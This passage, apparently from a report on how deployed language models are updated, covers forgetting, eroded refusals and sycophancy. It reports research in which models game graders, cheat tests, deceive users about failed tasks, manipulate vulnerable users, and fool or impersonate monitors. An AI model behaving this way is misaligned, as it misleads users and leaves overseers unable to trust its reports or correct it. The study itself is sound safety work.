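The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. When Shen and colleagues replayed earlier successes during the ordered fine-tuning, later losses shrank in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. They used one replayed batch for every new one, which roughly doubles the training work. Replay also requires the old data, which developers who adapt another company's model rarely have. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. Jupiter-N started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. The developers reused some of that data and had the unmodified model write more examples.

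Developers can also limit how much the new training changes the model, using a lower learning rate or a penalty for differing from the earlier version, but a tightly restricted model learns less.

Adapters, the small add-on weights described earlier, leave the original weights untouched, so removing an adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it affects every response, including those on old tasks. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues warn in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) that repeated updates of this kind often end in severe forgetting.

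*Merging* combines two checkpoints without further training, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

A smaller $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to the old version but loses some of the new skill. Responses don't change in proportion to the weights, so averaging the weights does not average the abilities. The developer therefore has to test each mixture. Some methods merge only selected layers, and *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing safeguards after fine-tuning, cites one called SafeMERGE.

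Finally, a company can restart from an earlier model, as Meta does for its characters. This prevents damage from building up in the weights from version to version. But the company has to pay for every later stage of training again, and it loses any improvement that its data and reward signals do not reproduce. It can also repeat the initial training on newer text, which is effective but, according to Behrouz and colleagues, too expensive for frequent updates.

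### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Refusing harmful requests is among the easiest behaviours for a model to lose. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on even common, harmless datasets could weaken refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. This mattered because OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta was releasing its Llama models openly.

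Current models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, started planning the robbery, while a version given the same amount of training on school mathematics still refused.

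Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapter-trained versions of the seven main models. Mathematics and medical exam questions usually did not, although mathematics raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. One possible reason for the difference is that training on general instruction data reinforces doing whatever the user asks. Training all the weights did more damage than training adapters. The original Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on the three instruction datasets, this rose to between 34% and 59% with adapters and between 54% and 84% with full training. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended 26 percentage points apart, so a developer who tests a recipe only once may get a good result by luck.

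These models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the fine-tuning had damaged the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But using activity at the last token before the response, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

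A damaged link should be easy to repair, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it was. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Making responses begin with a refusal phrase halved the success rate without any training. Adapters gave some protection, but less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

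This damage is harder to measure than it may seem from these figures. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with checkable answers. Their two 8-billion-weight models became less safe early in training but ended about as safe as they had started. Some smaller models learned to answer everything with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The same mistake is unlikely to explain Cao and colleagues' results, because they counted incoherent text separately and used two judges, which agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied. Tasks with checkable answers also did little harm in most of Cao and colleagues' models, so the two studies are closer than they look.

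The measured effect of medical fine-tuning on safety can vary greatly with the test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on the UltraMedical data gave unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points more often than its starting model. Another model, Aloe-Beta, gave them 35.8 points less often, which the study attributes to safety examples in its training data. But the study compared Aloe-Beta with a base model, which had never been trained to refuse anything, so almost any assistant training might have helped. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found nearly the reverse, with UltraMedical improving safety and Aloe reducing it.

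### How traits pass to later versions

New versions can also keep traits their developers would rather remove. *Inheritance* is the passing of a trait from one version to later ones through reused outputs, reward signals or weights. In a live loop like Cursor's, a habit stays in the weights until training changes it. Restarting from a base model prevents inheritance through the weights, but the trait can still return if the new training data contains responses from the old version or if the developer keeps the reward signal that produced it.

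ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is the best-documented case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed.

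The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 the following March, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of ChatGPT's personalities was "Nerdy", whose system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

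The prompt accounted for some of this, but it did not mention goblins. OpenAI used Codex to compare responses that contained creature words with others that didn't, on the same training tasks. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. Reinforcement learning had therefore been training the model to use these words, and the habit spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt.

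Training on the model's own outputs could then spread the habit further. Rewarded responses mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its responses became fine-tuning examples, which made it even more likely to use such words. In GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, OpenAI found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as goblins and gremlins, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

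After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that the stopgap instruction in Codex banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

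OpenAI has strong evidence that the reward signal favoured the words, but weaker evidence of how much the reused responses contributed, because it reported no experiment that trained the same model without them. A habit of agreeing slightly too often could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which are easy to find by keyword.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

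A model can pick up some traits from another model's text, even when the text seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats, as the teacher would. This effect, called *subliminal learning*, occurred reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

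The usual explanation is that a preference for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student built from the same model can best imitate those choices by shifting its internal activity in the same direction, so it picks up the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation and finds that transfer between different models is weaker.

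Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. A Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

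Later experiments add evidence for the effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. Preferences also passed through on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and others use to combine specialist models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill could pass too. A Qwen model with about 35 billion weights learned to count letters, then answered ordinary instructions. A copy fine-tuned on those answers got better at counting letters, while one trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at 26.6% accuracy. That experiment used adapters, so it does not contradict Nief and colleagues' result for full training.

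*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the effect by penalising drift from the original model, most heavily at the start of training. The students kept much of their improvement on the intended task. Data from a teacher with no special preference also sometimes shifted a student's preferences, so a developer needs to compare against a control model before attributing a shift to the teacher. The evidence so far comes from deliberate experiments, and nobody has shown how often subliminal learning happens in a normal product update.

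### Users as an unstated reward

Reused outputs have usually been selected, because people keep, publish or build on the responses they like. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when each version learns from the selected outputs of earlier ones. They gave a Qwen model with 4 billion weights 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program kept the correct solutions, choosing the shortest when a task had several, and the researchers fine-tuned the next version on them. After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two kinds of puzzle and by 401% in the third. Later versions also found much longer plans than the original could.

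Nobody defined a reward, yet the process is a form of reinforcement learning. In the policy gradient introduced earlier, each response pushes the weights by $R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. If $R$ is 1 for responses that people keep and 0 for the rest, the discarded responses drop out, and the average over $N$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{kept}} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses. Corrêa and colleagues prove the equivalence and extend it to a mix of current and older responses by reweighting the older ones.

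The reward is therefore whatever makes people keep a response. In the experiment, that was a correct and short plan. On the web, it might be a useful answer, a funny mistake or an answer that a safer model would have refused. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this implicit reward could work against safety training without any developer choosing it. Their experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is in practice, because a program that never makes mistakes stood in for the users, and the researchers tested the models on the same tasks that supplied the training data.

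### Models that sleep or edit themselves

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, announced in October 2026, aims to let models keep learning without losing what they already know. The model alternates between a "wake" phase, when it takes in new information, and a "sleep" phase, which Behrouz and colleagues divide into two stages. In the first, the model activates unused weights and distils recent knowledge into them from parts that change quickly, so new knowledge doesn't have to overwrite old knowledge. In the second, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice data and learns from it through reinforcement learning.

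Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped with learning new facts, long texts and sequences of tasks, but they present their distillation method as a proof of concept. The method requires a model whose parts update at different speeds, so a company could not add it to an ordinary deployed model without changing the model's design. Dreaming also trains the model on its own outputs, which is how the goblins spread.

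In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) updated a model without training it. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to mathematics problems, access to its own weights and a limited number of test runs. The model diagnosed its failures and wrote code that changed its weights directly. One common fault was repetition. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space.

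The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. The researchers' software tested each edit on reserved problems before accepting it. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew and changed nothing. Every session began from the original weights, so the results don't show that improvements accumulate over successive edits. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

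Fan and colleagues have shown that a model can improve itself in this way, but a product update would also have to preserve everything else the model does. Mathematics scores cannot show whether an edit has weakened refusals or introduced a new habit. Sleep and self-editing are still research methods, and companies' published accounts of their updates describe conventional training.

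## When training for approval goes wrong

Companies train on users' approval because they expect it to make their models more helpful. This expectation rests on three premises:

1. Users approve of responses that help them.
2. The reward signal records that approval.
3. The signal and the help stay linked when training pushes hard to raise the signal.

If all three are true, a rising score means a more helpful model; otherwise, the score can rise while users get worse responses.

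Users judge a model's help well when they can see the result and care about it, such as when a program now runs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why they judge it badly in other cases. People like responses that agree with them, they often rate a response before they see its consequences, and they can't see everything the model did. A few also reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

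A signal can also record approval inaccurately, even when the approval itself is sound. Meta AI's users presumably enjoyed the chats in which they left a heart, but training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye.

### Over-optimization

A score that accurately tracks response quality before training may stop doing so during training. *Over-optimization* is training beyond the point where a higher score means a better response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as the range in which raising the score lowers the quality it is meant to measure.

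The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality throughout a training run would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices. Finally, they trained a policy to raise a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

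The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains at first and $\beta$ how quickly further drift spoils the gain (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the penalty in earlier formulas). The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

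| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

At a distance of 8, the policy is worse than it was before training, though the score it was trained on would still be rising.

The same thing happened with rejection sampling, where the researchers kept the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. They chose a formula for this case using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores for values up to 60,000. The formula probably describes something real about the process, since it held well beyond the data used to choose it.

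Larger reward models and more data both led to better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing drift from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

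Random noise in the scores cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. For every extra point of score, expected quality then rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of each gain in score reflects better quality. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it. Quality falls only when the noise is unusually distributed or when the policy can exploit systematic errors, such as a grader's bias toward long answers.

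The experiment used GPT-3 models and a stand-in for human judgment, so a company can't use it to predict where today's models will peak. But the same pattern has appeared in quite different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses, and correcting for length did not remove the problem. Version 12 of Meta's characters is a likely example from a live product.

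In a more recent case, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. Rosu and Wang first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings looked, or for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target were harder to exploit, but training still had to include targets with nothing to find to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms.

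### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented failure of approval training in a widely used product. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

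The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid response has the higher weighted total as long as the primary signal has over two-thirds of the weight. If that weight starts at 80% and each of three changes lowers it by 6 percentage points, any one change leaves it at 74% and training still favours the candid response, but all three leave it at 62% and training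 starts to favour the flattering one.

The tests before release mostly looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose to launch the new version.

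The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update in particular. It relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it largely measured whether people liked the responses, which is what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. When a company both trains and tests a model for approval, a good result shows that the training worked but doesn't show that it helped users.

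OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it reported no experiment that trained the same model without the thumbs signal. It also saw memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens in general. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with advice people come to regret, but less with flattery they never recognize. Long-term signals are also hard to predict, as Han and colleagues warned.

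### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had simulated what might happen if a company kept training on thumbs. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training. Simulated users talked to it and rated its responses, the researchers trained it on the highest and lowest ratings, and the new version went back to the users for another round. There were four settings:

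| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about an error they could not see | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The pleasant experience that followed a harmful choice | To leave out the risks |
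| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which is perhaps not surprising, since every simulated user rewarded it. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users prefer good advice. Only a small group, whose background information described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly.

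The problem is hard to find when a model targets only some users. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users and a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none are bad, and otherwise there will usually be only a few. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding safety data throughout training reduced the manipulation only a little but improved scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using other models to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the trained models reason privately, much of the reasoning consisted of excuses for whatever behavior training had rewarded.

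The simulations show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of susceptible users. They can't show how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers decided what each user would reward and wrote fairly obvious clues to the users' characters. Williams and colleagues call the risky-choice setting unrealistic.

Later evidence supports parts of the result. The GPT-4o update suggests that real ratings can push a deployed model towards validating users, though OpenAI described a general personality change, not special treatment of susceptible people. Kongsilp's 2026 simulations, in which users thanked the assistant for failures they could not see, support the booking result. The booking problem also doesn't require unusual users, because anyone who can't see the error may reward the lie.

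### Models that aim at the grader

Composer's broken tool calls and the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot could both develop without the model having any concept of a grader, which here means anything that scores the model, whether a program, another model or a monitoring system. Training made a rewarded habit more common. In *reward-seeking*, by contrast, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

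Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking while the grader rewards what the developer wants, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one then behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed:

1. They made two copies of one checkpoint.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
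3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

The checkpoints came from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
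|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Another experiment makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply believe whatever documents they learn from. Across 14 coding tests, the researchers varied who preferred trivial habits, such as using double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, but how they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

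A model can act to please the grader without mentioning it. In tests designed to expose reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Training that taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, a form of reward hacking, raised the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

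It isn't clear how general this is. The o3 trend varied between tests, and the checkpoints were not the model OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues have shown that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that it always does.

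### Why such traits spread

A trait's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward both affect how far it spreads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe this. If a behaviour appears in a share $q$ of responses, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q), \qquad L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $c$ is a constant for the training recipe and $g$ is how many standard deviations the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives. The factor $q(1-q)$ is about 0.01 for a behaviour in 1% of responses and 0.25 for one in half of them, so $L$ grows about 25 times as fast in the second case. A rare habit with a small advantage may therefore look harmless for much of a run before it spreads quickly. Beam's developers compared predictions with results from 318 training runs. Frequency and advantage together predicted the outcome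 better than frequency alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Variety in training may be one such pressure towards reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick for one coding task earns rewards only on similar tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn them on any task, and success in one environment strengthens the habit in the others. This assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and that the habit transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. Variety also favours good general skills such as arithmetic, which, as one reader of the post pointed out, transfers widely but isn't reward-seeking.

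### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty for reward hacking can apply only to hacks that a grader detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that monitors which work early in training can fail to detect later hacks, because training reinforces the hacks they miss. A policy trained against a model judge can learn hacks too subtle for the judge to catch, or trick the judge by impersonating it.

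Under policy gradient training, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack, which may lower its reward, or it can hack in a way that the monitor misses without losing any reward.

Hu and colleagues instead let the model learn from the hacks that a monitor detects, but confine that learning to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This also prevented some hacks that the monitor had missed. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

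### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder when real users supply the reward. A simulated test covers only the failures its author thought of, but a programmer with work to finish will notice others. But a user's reaction can correct the model only if the user sees the problem, dislikes it and reacts in a way that lowers the reward.

| Behaviour | Can the user see it? | Does the user dislike it? | Likely reaction |
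|---|---|---|---|
| An edit that breaks the program | Yes, soon | Yes | Undoes the edit or complains |
| A false report that a booking succeeded | Not at first | Yes, once they find out | Thanks the assistant |
| Flattery about a weak plan | Yes, but it may look like honest praise | Often not | Gives a thumbs-up |

Cursor's claim is convincing for the broken edit because the programmer wants working code, can see that the edit failed, and provides a signal by removing it. A subtle security flaw in code that runs would be more like the false booking, since the programmer might keep the code for months.

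The reward doesn't always reflect failures, even visible ones. Users' reactions corrected neither of Composer's two hacks, so Cursor's staff had to fix the reward themselves.

User approval can encourage flattery. If a model praises a bad business plan, the person who wrote the plan might give the response a thumbs-up, while a simulated grader with a written standard of candour might mark it down. Training on feedback from more users would then strengthen the model's habit of flattery.

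Users helped expose GPT-4o's sycophancy within days of the full release, which supports Cursor's position. But OpenAI learned of it after the model had done well on both the reward signal and the A/B test, and the behaviour was extreme enough for people to object. A model that praised its users slightly too often might please them just as reliably without prompting complaints.

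## Testing updates and detecting changes

A company has several chances to find a fault in an update before most of its users do. After withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that every candidate at the time went through automated tests, hands-on use by experts, safety tests and a small A/B test. A company can also release an update to a few users first, and return to the old version if problems appear.

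| Check | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Lower scores in maths, coding or chat | Anything the test questions leave out |
| Expert use | Odd tone, and faults nobody thought to test for | Rare faults and slow effects |
| Safety tests | Help with dangerous requests | Bad behaviour that no attacker asked for |
| Small A/B test | Changes in ratings and use among real users | Rare harms, and faults that users like |
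| Gradual rollout | Faults that show up only among many users | Faults that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts |
| Rollback | Nothing, but it ends the exposure | Harm that has already happened |

### Before users see the new version

*Offline evaluations* test the candidate model on fixed questions, without involving users. They are quick enough for Cursor to run before every release in its five-hour loop, but they detect only the problems someone wrote a test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 and added one after the rollback. Turning each past failure into a test is standard practice in software. It stops the same fault from coming back unnoticed but does much less to catch the next one, which is usually different.

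A test can also cover the right ability and still give an unclear result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before the model's release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A company comparing two versions has the same problem, and somebody has to read the transcripts to tell whether a higher score means the new version solves more tasks or cheats on more of them.

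Having experts talk with the model is the check most likely to catch a fault that nobody predicted. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks", and the staff who run them know its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But testers hold few conversations, so they can miss uncommon faults. If they see no fault in $n$ conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). After 300 conversations without a fault, the rate could still be about 1%, which would affect a very large number of people if the chatbot is popular.

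In 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. This addresses the decision that went wrong with GPT-4o, but managers under pressure to release will find it hard to overrule good metrics because of testers' impressions.

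### How large an A/B test has to be

A/B tests are good at measuring common behaviour. For rare harms they need far more conversations than people tend to expect. If $p_1$ is the rate of harmful events under the old version and $p_2$ the rate under the new one, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

conversations. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

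Suppose an update doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 conversations. The formula gives a sample size of about 2.4 million conversations per group. The company could then expect about 24 harmful conversations with the old version and 47 with the new one. With only 100,000 conversations per group, it could expect an average of one and two, which are too few to draw a conclusion from.

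A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily collect 2.4 million conversations, but recognising the harmful ones is harder. If a classifier catches every harmful conversation but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, an increase from 1 to 2 harmful conversations per 100,000 raises the flagged rate only from about 101 to 102 per 100,000. Detecting that change takes about 160 million conversations per group. Reviewers could bring the number back down to 2.4 million by reading every flagged conversation, about 4,800 in all, provided they judged them correctly. Whether the company can run this test therefore depends on its reviewers as much as on its traffic.

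The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. If a few susceptible users account for most of the harm, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the test needs to be even larger, or the company needs to look at those users separately.

### Rollout and rollback

In a gradual rollout, a company might give a new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Waiting between steps protects users by giving problems time to surface before the version spreads further. The faulty GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days. Holding it at 1% for a week would still have exposed about 5 million people, probably enough to produce the same complaints.

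OpenAI also proposed an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try a version early and comment on it. Volunteers notice things that ratings don't capture, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, so their approval is weak evidence of how the model will treat someone who is lonely or in distress.

Rollback restores the old weights, but it does not undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. Conversations recorded under the faulty version can also still end up in training data unless staff remove them. Rollback also takes time. The GPT-4o rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems across the service.

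Very frequent updates leave little time to test each one. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's lasts as long as 33 of Cursor's five-hour update cycles. Cursor can use a test that long to evaluate its training method, but dozens of newer checkpoints could be released before a test of any one checkpoint finished.

### How small losses accumulate

Most release checks compare a candidate with the version it will replace. Suppose a company updates its model weekly and accepts a loss of up to half a point on some test, since half a point hardly matters. Every update can pass this check while the model steadily gets worse. After 26 updates, it may have lost 13 points. If $s_t$ is the score after update $t$ and $\delta$ is the permitted loss, the rule $s_t \ge s_{t-1} - \delta$ guarantees only that

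$$s_t \ge s_0 - t\,\delta$$

Developers can fix this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version and limiting the total loss. With a total limit of two points, the model in this example could lose half a point four times, but a fifth such loss would block the release.

A fixed comparison is also easier to make reliably, because an accumulated loss is larger than a weekly one. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, these are the numbers of questions each version must answer for an 80% chance of detecting a fall, again at 5% significance:

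| Fall in accuracy | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about 100,000 |
| 2 points | about 6,500 |
| 13 points | about 180 |

Testing both versions on the same questions usually lowers these numbers. Even so, few tests could detect a loss of half a point, so "no significant difference from last week" is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

The company should rerun the old checkpoint each time instead of relying on its stored scores. Otherwise, a change in the grader model or the serving settings could look like a change in the model being tested. Like Meta's reward model, a test written for last year's conversations can also become unreliable as conversations change. A company may sometimes have good reason to change the baseline, but it should record how much loss it accepted.

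With live users, the equivalent is a *holdback group*, a small share of users who stay on an old version for months. Meta tested each of its eight post-launch versions against the previous one for a week, and the measured changes in engagement breadth would compound to about 21%. Some of the gains may have come from novelty that wore off. A holdback group would show how much of the 21% remained at the end.

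### What OpenAI changed by November 2026

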